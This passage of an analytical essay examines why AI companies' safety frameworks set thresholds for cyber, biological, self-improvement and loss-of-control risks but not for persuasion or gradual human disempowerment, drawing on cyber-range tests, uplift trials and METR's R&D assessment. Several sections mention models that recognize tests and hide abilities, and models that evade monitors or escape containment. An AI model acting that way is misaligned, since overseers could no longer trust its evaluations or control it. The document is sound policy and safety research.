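Meta admits that its threat modeling for loss of control "remains nascent". It also calls its methods of assessing killer drones and the gradual erosion of human oversight nascent, and sets no threshold for either. Within loss of control, however, it thought its threat models for two failures were mature enough to set thresholds. It left the erosion of oversight and an AI's escape from containment for research. Measurability therefore explains quite well which parts of loss of control got thresholds in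 Meta's framework, but less well why Meta took up such an immature subject.

Other companies rely on different evidence. Google DeepMind can accept a model that has reached its warning level for misalignment if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would create a material risk of significant harm. According to Chin and colleagues, xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while Naver, a South Korean company, reviews a model's capabilities periodically and after major improvements. If these companies had listed loss of control only because a well-developed test for it existed, they would probably agree more about what the test should measure.

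OpenAI has acted more as the measurability explanation predicts. In 2025 it moved autonomous replication and long-range autonomy to its research list because the threat models for both were immature. But OpenAI is only one company, and Meta did the opposite a year later.

### Whether the harm itself must be measurable

A defender of the measurability explanation can reply that persuasion was never measurable in the sense OpenAI requires, because no test of it closely tracks the potential for severe harm. An experiment can show that a chatbot moved people's opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, but that shift does not measure damage to a society.

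Suppose a chatbot shifts the average participant's opinion by five points in a laboratory. If every party in an election uses a similar chatbot, the effects may largely cancel out. If one party has much better access to voters, the same chatbot might decide a close result. Or voters might forget the conversation before election day. The five-point score is the same in all three cases. On this view, persuasion, like gradual disempowerment, has no usable test, and the measurability explanation predicts its absence from most lists.

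This reply has considerable merit. The Google DeepMind researchers don't claim that their experiments measure severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to cause real harm to participants, so they measure small changes and treat them as an indicator of larger risks. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a change of mind might result from honest arguments as well as manipulative ones. King cautions that behavior in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behavior outside it.

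But tests for the listed risks don't measure the final harm either. No ethical experiment can count the deaths from a biological attack, so testers measure whether a novice gets useful help, and a threat model connects that help to a catastrophe. The connection is stronger for biology than for persuasion. One successful attack with a dangerous pathogen could kill a great many people whatever anyone else did beforehand, while a persuasive chatbot has to overcome rival campaigns, news coverage and people's existing loyalties. This is a good reason to trust the biology tests more, but the difference is one of degree, and companies still have to decide how much they are willing to assume about the steps between the test and the harm.

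For loss of control, the companies assume a great deal. Meta writes that it assumes catastrophic harm would "eventually materialize" if an AI system stopped performing as intended, but it doesn't measure that step or describe how the harm would come about. Google DeepMind's thresholds for automated AI research rest partly on a similar assumption. The company worries that a model with this ability could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks", and it includes structural risks among the possible paths to severe harm. Laboratory tests can measure a model's ability to do AI research, but not how well society will cope with the results.

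The reply therefore helps explain why persuasion was left out, but makes it harder to explain why loss of control was included. If testers only need to measure a relevant ability, then persuasion was testable and OpenAI dropped it anyway. If the test must also track the harm closely, then persuasion fails, but so does most of what Meta and Google DeepMind measure for loss of control. A company willing to assume that a model that evades its monitors would cause catastrophic harm could assume the same of a model that manipulates millions of voters. Meta may have good reasons to treat the two differently, such as a belief that an uncontrolled AI would do far more damage, but those reasons concern the severity of the harm rather than how well it can be measured.

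Measurability was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a risk to be listed, but it comes much closer to being necessary for a working threshold. Meta set thresholds only for the parts of loss of control that it thought it could measure, and Google DeepMind developed experiments to go with its threshold for manipulation. OpenAI, which had to include manipulation for regulators, has not defined any tiers for it. The definition of severe harm explains why companies treat persuasion differently better than measurability does, and a long-standing fear of misaligned AI better explains why they took up loss of control before they had good tests for it.

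## How well weapons, cyber and autonomy risks can be measured

The measurability explanation depends on the listed risks having good tests. Cyberattacks do, since testers can now watch a model break into a simulated company. Biological risks are harder to measure, because the quick tests no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones and the slow tests give unclear results. For AI self-improvement, the most important evidence comes from estimates of how fast a company is progressing, not from testing a model, and evaluators argue about how much of that speed is due to AI.

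### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI models try to break into them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes the results from AISI's hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weak route planted for models to find. AISI gave the models an objective but no help along the way.

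Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of successful runs, and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times and costs. The table also includes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish an easier AISI range called The Last Ones.

| Model | Range | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
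| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Last Ones is a much weaker network. The attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of those steps on average, so models took about eight months to go from sometimes beating a weak network to always beating a hardened one.

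Zero Energy tests OpenAI's threshold almost directly. OpenAI rates a model Critical if, for example, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI concluded that its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

Zero Energy had automated security software, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access once someone noticed them, or do real damage. A typical run of 15 hours might give a good team plenty of time to spot something odd, but a model that expected defenders might have behaved more carefully. Meta's framework allows a high rating only if the model compromises a network without triggering an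 alert, so a result that supports OpenAI's rating would not be enough to determine Meta's.

Other test conditions also make it hard to tell what the result means for real attacks. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so it has fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". More money, better supporting software or a human guide could all have improved the models' performance.

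GPT-6 Astra did less well against real products. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14% and 17% on the first three levels and also solved none of the Elite challenges. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

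Even a perfect test of hacking ability would not measure the harm from hacking. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method security analysts already use, which breaks cyber risk into how often attacks occur, how vulnerable the targets are and how much each successful attack costs. Zero Energy provides evidence about vulnerability, but very little about the other two. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the method assumes human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable.

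Defenders can use the same models. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the UK's technology department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes weekly sessions in which specialists used AI to look for unknown flaws in the government's public code. Suppose a new model doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, but defenders use it to fix enough flaws to halve the number of targets worth attacking. Expected losses would stay the same even though the model's hacking score had risen sharply. Total harm from hacking therefore depends partly on how society responds, as it does with structural risks. But as with biological attacks, a single successful attack can do serious harm, such as one on a hospital or power grid.

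AISI's tests also go out of date quickly. Once the leading models all pass a test, it can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded its projections again.

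### Biological weapons

Testers cannot let a model carry out a biological attack in a simulation to see whether it works, so they rely on two substitutes, knowledge benchmarks and controlled uplift trials. Benchmarks are quick and cheap to run, but they measure only what the model knows. Uplift trials measure whether people do better with the model's help, but they take much longer.

The benchmarks were always better for ruling out danger than for showing that a model is dangerous, because a model that knows virology may still be of little help to a novice. This weakness hardly mattered while models failed the benchmarks.

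Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that a model's risk is low, but passing the tests isn't enough to argue strongly that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". A model in this zone is clearly close to the threshold, but nobody can say whether it has crossed it.

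In RAND's controlled trial of models from 2023, teams only had to plan an attack on paper. A laboratory trial goes further because participants have to do the physical work. Anthropic supported an extensive one but says the results remain ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Trials also need many participants to detect differences in success rates that are small but important. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a demanding laboratory procedure using the internet alone, and a model would raise this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 435 people in each group. With 50 in each group, they would expect two or three successes without the model and five with it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A small trial could therefore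 find no significant effect even if the model doubles the number of novices who succeed.

Participants in such a trial also differ from terrorists. They work with harmless materials, have a safe place to work and can't spend a year trying again. These differences may make the real task easier or harder than the trial, and adding participants would not show which.

Anthropic dealt with the ambiguity by acting as if its models had crossed the threshold. Since May 2025, it has applied stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse to relevant models, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. These safeguards were manageable enough that Anthropic could adopt them without knowing whether the models had crossed the threshold. It did need a definite answer to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would create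 agreement about the danger, but concluded that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

This problem would be worse for a threshold for gradual disempowerment. A developer can do little about that risk alone, so the evidence would have to convince governments from the start.

### AI self-improvement

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is that the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is that AI brings about a generational improvement in OpenAI's models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. For example, if a new generation took five months in 2024, it would have to take one month.

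No one can run the second test on a model before using it. Someone has to decide what counts as a generation, measure the company's progress over several months and work out whether AI caused the change. By the time OpenAI could confirm it had reached the threshold, the acceleration would have been under way for months.

According to GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Before February 2026 the threshold was lower, and a model would reach it if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Anthropic thus replaced the description of a job, which a tester could at least try to turn into tasks, with a rate of progress.

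Anthropic first relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models were below the threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people are generally bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

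METR then spent 11 weeks investigating inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on one of the most important measurements in AI safety.

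METR's best estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

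This measurement is much weaker than the one from Zero Energy. The main estimate depends on an index that combines benchmark scores, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show much further progress. METR also compared recent progress with 2024 and 2025, whereas version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. If progress was faster in the later period, a doubling on METR's measure would be a bigger change than the doubling in the policy.

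The estimates are also close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. Anthropic also acknowledged in the private version that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, yet that difference decides the outcome under a rule with a threshold at 2.

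METR and Anthropic agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

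On November 10, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in its current ones. This is a sensible precaution, since waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of an early warning. But it means that the most consequential threshold crossing Anthropic has reported in 2026 was based on a forecast. In principle, the company could do the same for a structural risk if it were willing to rely on its expectations about the economy.

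The benchmarks also leave out the parts of research that are hardest to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a promising research direction takes similar judgment, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. If judgment becomes the bottleneck, rapid progress on benchmarks could overstate how close AI is to doing research alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also state in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

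### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Difficulties like these were one reason Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026. In that version, which it has since revised, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The thresholds were ambiguous, which had weakened the public case for taking the risks seriously. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company could not meet some of the higher requirements alone, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable state hackers, which RAND considers currently impossible.

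Another reason, which GovAI points out, is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because a positive finding could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. When the evidence permits either answer, such an incentive could easily affect the result without anyone being dishonest. A clear test, such as whether GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the simulated network, leaves less room for this.

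Version 3 replaces some of the fixed rules with a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain what the models can do, how this might lead to harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic also publishes a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals and grades itself on them. GovAI welcomes the greater openness but notes that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress, and that outside review of the reports is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

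A written assessment can use evidence that doesn't fit a pass-or-fail test, so it suits slow societal harms better than a capability threshold does. Yet version 3 narrowed Anthropic's list of risks in some respects. It dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and cyber operations, and according to GovAI, Anthropic didn't explain why. Cyber operations had never been a formal category with their own threshold, but dropping them would have been odd if ease of testing had been the main consideration.

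### Undefined limits and models that recognize tests

Many frameworks don't specify how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54%.

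All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they will accept. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, numerical or verbal. A company can therefore test a model's abilities very well and still have no stated rule for deciding whether the resulting risk is too high. Most companies also scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown risks, because they tended to focus on set categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks. This makes them less likely to discover a new kind of harm and then look for a way to test for it.

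Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do, and some of the scoring was subjective. They also suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, the comparison undercuts the idea that the standard list consists of risks with precise limits. A threshold can look exact because it has a name and a level, even when it depends largely on judgments the company has yet to make.

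AI testing also has a problem that aircraft testing doesn't, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently. It could hide an ability or act more safely than it would in ordinary use. A model cannot fake a successful attack on Zero Energy, so the positive findings for the Astra models still hold. A failure is less conclusive, since the model may have held back or testers may not have found the right way to bring out its abilities. AISI acknowledges the second possibility for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

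The problem is worst for loss of control, where testers want to know how a model behaves when it thinks no one is checking. Measures of a whole society, such as employment figures and tax revenues, have plenty of other weaknesses, but they are better than tests of a model in this respect, because a model can't improve them by noticing that it is being evaluated.

### How far the difference is one of degree

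Jackson and colleagues argue that measuring a model's abilities is only the first step in estimating risk. The estimate also requires describing how harm would arise among people, technology and institutions, and how likely each step is. Nuclear engineers have done this on a large scale since 1975, but AI failures are much harder to specify in advance. Jackson and colleagues covered only cyber, CBRN and some loss-of-control risks, and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. They left out labor displacement, but thought some of the same questions about method might apply to it.

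Gradual disempowerment is harder to measure than hacking. AISI can run an entire attack in a simulation before a model's release, but nobody can do the equivalent for an economy or a state. Biological risk is in between. Testers can examine the difficult steps separately, and they don't have to predict how millions of people will respond to one another.

The gap in measurability between gradual disempowerment and AI self-improvement is much smaller. For both, evaluators need to measure how fast or how far the way people work is changing, which they can observe only over time. They have to choose a baseline and separate AI's contribution from other causes, and they may get a firm answer only when the change is well advanced. For self-improvement, METR could work with one company's records and an index of progress that researchers broadly understand. The data on disempowerment are spread across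 many institutions, and there is no agreed unit for people's influence over their government.

These advantages make self-improvement easier to measure than structural risks, but only by degree, and secrecy offsets some of them. Economists can check a government's figures for wages and employment, whereas Anthropic has redacted most of METR's best evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless both set thresholds for self-improvement, accepting uncertain estimates, contested causes and, in Anthropic's case, a forecast in place of an observation. A company that applied the same standard to structural risks could not reject a threshold merely because the measurement would be rough. It would have to argue that better data could never fill the gaps, or that the risk is not its responsibility.

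## The case that structural risks resist thresholds in principle

Data that is missing today may become available later, so anyone who claims that no data could ever support a threshold for gradual disempowerment has to argue from the nature of thresholds. The best such argument starts from the fact that a model's abilities are only one factor in how much harm follows from it. This is a strong argument against thresholds on a single model's abilities, but a much weaker one against system-level thresholds, which are triggered by the measured state of a society or market.

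### Why no cut-off on capability separates the cases

Let harm depend on three things: the capability of the available models (*c*), how widely and in what roles people adopt them (*a*), and the state of institutions such as labor law, taxation and elections (*s*). Write the harm as *h*(*c*, *a*, *s*), and let *L* be the most harm a society will accept. A threshold at capability *T* works if

*h*(*c*, *a*, *s*) ≤ *L* whenever *c* is below *T*, for every plausible *a* and *s*.

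A developer could then ignore adoption and institutions, because a model below the threshold would be acceptable in any plausible society.

A useful capability threshold for disempowerment must meet two conditions. Systems below it must not disempower people, and models above it must be dangerous in the circumstances where people are likely to use them. The first condition is too easy to meet on its own. A threshold just above the pocket calculator would meet it, because pocket calculators have not disempowered anyone, but every language model would exceed that threshold, including those that leave people better off. The in-principle argument is that no capability threshold for disempowerment meets both conditions.

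For a weapon, testers can come close to meeting both by assuming a worst-case user, the shortcut that Shevlane and colleagues recommended. The assumption is realistic because one attacker is enough. If hundreds of millions of people can use a model, a few of them may well want to cause mass casualties, so the worst user a tester can imagine may not be very different from the model's worst actual user. Disempowerment, however, depends on what most firms, agencies and households do. The worst case is a society in which nearly all of them use AI to replace people and no institution compensates for it, and such a society may not exist. A developer that assumed the worst anyway would have to restrict even models that were doing good everywhere people used them.

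In an imaginary example, two countries measure harm on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as the limit. In one country, strong institutions keep harm at 4 even with a model that scores 90 on a test of general working ability. In the other, firms use a model that scores 50 to replace their staff, and harm reaches 6. A threshold above 50 permits the harmful case, while a threshold at 50 or below also restricts the more capable model in the country where its effects are acceptable. A more accurate test would not help, because the difference in harm comes from the countries' institutions and how their firms use the models.

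This step relies on the claim that the same AI ability can strengthen people in one setting and displace them in another. Some evidence comes from an experiment cited in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026). Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than a control group on exams without it, while students who used a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers showed no such decline. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) expresses the same idea in a mathematical model of "adaptive capacity", which helps people cope when their field changes. The effect of extra AI assistance on the growth of this capacity equals −α times a positive quantity. Extra assistance therefore slows the growth when α is positive, which is the case if AI substitutes for people's own exploration, and speeds it up when α is negative.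 Testing the AI model alone would not reveal the sign of α. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question.

Park and colleagues also provide the best counterexample to the argument, because they derive a threshold of AI capability beyond which human skill falls sharply. In their model, skill grows with practice and fades with disuse, and people delegate more tasks when AI outperforms them and when their peers delegate. In simulations, average skill stays above 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 as long as AI's ability is below 0.80 of an expert's. Skill falls to 0.59 when AI reaches 0.85, and to 0.16 when it reaches 0.90. They put the critical point at about 0.85.

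However, the critical point ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 depending on how fast people learn and forget, how much their peers influence them and how many kinds of task AI covers, none of which a capability test measures. A rule that people must do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill than the simulation's baseline. Park and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023. On a literal reading, the world crossed the threshold then, and the threshold cannot distinguish between the leading models released since. Skill is also different from influence over an employer or a government.

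Governments could still use a test of whether AI can do most work at a competitive price to decide when to start watching for disempowerment, but not to decide when to act.

### Context matters for weapons too

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the argument in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people use it. A phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary email about a deadline. The malicious part is the linked web page or the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

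Structural risks seem to depend on context in this way. A request to process a batch of invoices doesn't show whether the firm has just dismissed its clerks. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that their essay is "primarily about misuse", and biological weapons are one of their main examples. Biological risk also depends on context, because a model does not supply an attacker's materials or laboratory skills. Companies set biological thresholds anyway, by making assumptions about the attacker's skill, money and time. Dependence on context is therefore not enough to rule out a threshold, and the case against one for disempowerment also depends on there being no realistic worst-case user to assume.

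Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to find out what attackers could do with the best available systems, as an early warning for the people who run defenses such as email filters. Someone could also test for structural risks to give a similar warning, and send the results to a labor ministry instead of the team that decides on a release.

They also suggest that people keep looking for safety inside the model because finding it there would be convenient for everyone. A company could decide with confidence what to release, and it would be fairly clear who was to blame when something went wrong. This adds a motive to the measurability explanation, since companies may prefer testable risks partly because tests limit their responsibility.

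In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at that of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements don't help in choosing between them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take a similar position on thresholds. They describe ways to make capability thresholds more robust, such as linking them to detailed harm scenarios, but consider such thresholds poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights.

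### Ten acceptable releases

Another difficulty is that harm can build up from steps that each look harmless. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent AI causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, many lesser harms weaken a society until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment have worn down trust and economic stability. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, and the blackouts lead to market crashes, riots and eventually wars.

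The standard list includes the cyberattack in this story, but not the social fragility that makes it so destructive. If a developer prevented the attack, another shock could still bring the society down.

Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. To see how this affects a threshold, take an invented example in which people make 90% of a society's important decisions and AI systems make the rest. Each new model release cuts the human share by 8% of its current level, and a regulator blocks any release that would cut it by more than 10%.

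| Releases so far | Human share of decisions | Cut made by the latest release | Total cut since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | – | – |
| 1 | 82.8% | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 64.5% | 8% | 28% |
| 7 | 50.2% | 8% | 44% |
| 8 | 46.2% | 8% | 49% |
| 10 | 39.1% | 8% | 57% |

The regulator never blocks a release, yet AI makes most of the decisions from the eighth release onwards. The releases even appear to become milder when measured in percentage points, since the first reduces the human share of decisions by 7.2 points and the tenth by only 3.4.

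A limit on the total decline would solve this problem. If the regulator acted once the human share had fallen by a quarter from its starting level, it would act after the fourth release. The example therefore counts against thresholds that compare each model with the previous one, but not against those that use a fixed starting point.

The example also assumes that someone can count important decisions and work out how much each release contributed to the total. Even a perfect count might not measure influence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, a minister who lets an AI decide thousands of routine permit applications loses very little influence if she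 could take the job back next week.

Misuse risks can build up in the same way if developers compare each new model with the AI already available, as the Frontier Model Forum warned. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they do this or use a baseline from before modern AI. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes a similar effect when companies relax their safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. A fixed baseline year, like the one OpenAI uses for biological threats, partly solves the problem, and a government could choose one for structural harms too.

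Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track the combined effect of so many small disruptions. She replies that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, which could look for compounding effects and early signs of instability. This is a good reason to want such monitoring, but it does not show that it would work. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to identify the early warning signs. She recommends setting a critical threshold by combining risk assessment, historical trends, expert opinion and regular updates, and leaves the details to other work.

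### No single responsible actor

Ten different companies might have made the ten releases, and none of them would have cut the human share by more than 8%. It would then be unclear which developer a rule should apply to. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as risks in which a single agent causes harm along a fairly direct path. Gradual loss of control involves many agents and feedback between them. Chin adds that its source, AI with general abilities, is "largely desirable", which makes it hard to limit in the model itself. Most efforts to reduce the risk would have to come later, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

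But researchers can measure a harm without identifying who caused it. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 AI agents based on GPT models a choice of roads and a routing tip. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all get stuck on one road. In a mixed group of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

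Testing 50 agents revealed the traffic jam, which a test of one agent could not have done. A regulator could set a limit on the average journey without deciding which agent was at fault. Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing populations of agents wherever the agents share resources.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each agent served one user. The teams produced worse results for the users as a group in every setting, even when the agents could communicate. In a simulation of personal assistants, the single agent fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often as the teams did. These settings were small and artificial, and they had an agreed measure of success, which a whole society lacks. Still, the results show that laboratories can observe some harmful interactions before release.

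The lack of a responsible actor makes responding to structural risks harder more than it hinders measuring them, because someone has to act when a system-level threshold is crossed. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor a sector and share data, much as regulators track risks to the whole financial system. Governments would have to give these bodies powers that no developer has.

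A milder form of the problem affects the standard list. An attacker could combine several companies' models, none of which is dangerous enough alone. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no consensus on which capabilities are necessary for loss of control or at what level they become dangerous. It also notes that thresholds for individual capabilities usually don't account for how those capabilities might compound.

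### No outside reference point

A virologist can mark a model's answer to a laboratory question as right or wrong, but nobody can grade a society this way. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of the systems they want to measure have no external reference points for how well they serve people. The experts who might judge a society, and the wishes they would judge it against, are products of that society.

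Familiar indicators could improve as people lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" form of disempowerment in which the economy grows, crime falls and public services become more efficient, while citizens have less and less say. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* identifies a similar problem on a smaller scale. People may complete tasks faster with AI while their adaptive capacity grows more slowly, so current performance is a poor guide to how they would cope with a change.

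A threshold, however, requires only a measure that falls when people's influence over their society falls, and a past level to compare it with. Researchers could ask whether citizens can still do particular things, such as remove a government, without measuring how well the society serves them overall.

This reply does not work for measures of public satisfaction. If AI companions and AI-written media shape what people want, people may be content because they are governed well or because they have been effectively persuaded, and researchers could not easily tell which from a survey.

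### No society without AI for comparison

Even a reliable measure of lost influence would not show that AI had caused the loss. An uplift trial has a control group that works without the model, but if AI spreads everywhere, no country can serve as a control group. Even countries that hold back will be affected by trade and competition with those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that economies and states have always needed human labor, so nobody has seen how they behave without that need.

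Comparing countries is a partial substitute. Park and colleagues fitted their model to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for reliance on technology. Adoption ranged from 2% in Indonesia in 2003 to 97% in Sweden, and scores fell more steeply in high-adoption countries such as Sweden and Finland. But the study measured internet adoption rather than AI use, and Sweden differs from Indonesia in many other ways.

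Their results also show how hard it is to foresee a tipping point. Park and colleagues compared several explanations for the decline in average scores across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their own model, which predicts a sudden collapse at high levels of AI capability, fitted the seven available data points only slightly better than one kind of smooth decline did. A regulator with only this record could not know whether a collapse was coming, let alone where to set a threshold.

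A government could avoid part of the problem by committing to act when people's influence falls to a set level, whatever the cause. It would still have to identify the cause to choose a remedy, because a tax on AI companies would achieve little if a change in electoral law had caused the decline. But it might not need proof of the cause. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only that automation is "plausibly" a substantial cause of faster progress, and a structural threshold could use the same standard.

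### Disagreement over what counts as empowerment

Suppose AI does nearly all paid work and the state gives everyone a generous income. Some people would say that AI had freed them from jobs they disliked, and others that they now depended on a government with no need of them. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about which kinds of influence are worth having.

Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. One group may control a situation that another has lost control of, and a person may lose control of small matters while keeping it over large ones. An index that averaged everyone's influence could stay constant while power moved from workers to shareholders. Even within military AI, gradual disempowerment has no settled definition, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls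 for more exploratory research to define it clearly.

But all thresholds involve value judgments, including British limits on nuclear risk and OpenAI's definition of severe harm. People who disagree about the generous income might still agree that a society has disempowered its citizens if no vote, strike or lawsuit can change what its government does. Disagreement about values is a good reason for a legislature, rather than a company, to choose the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to involve the public in such choices, such as panels that represent different interests.

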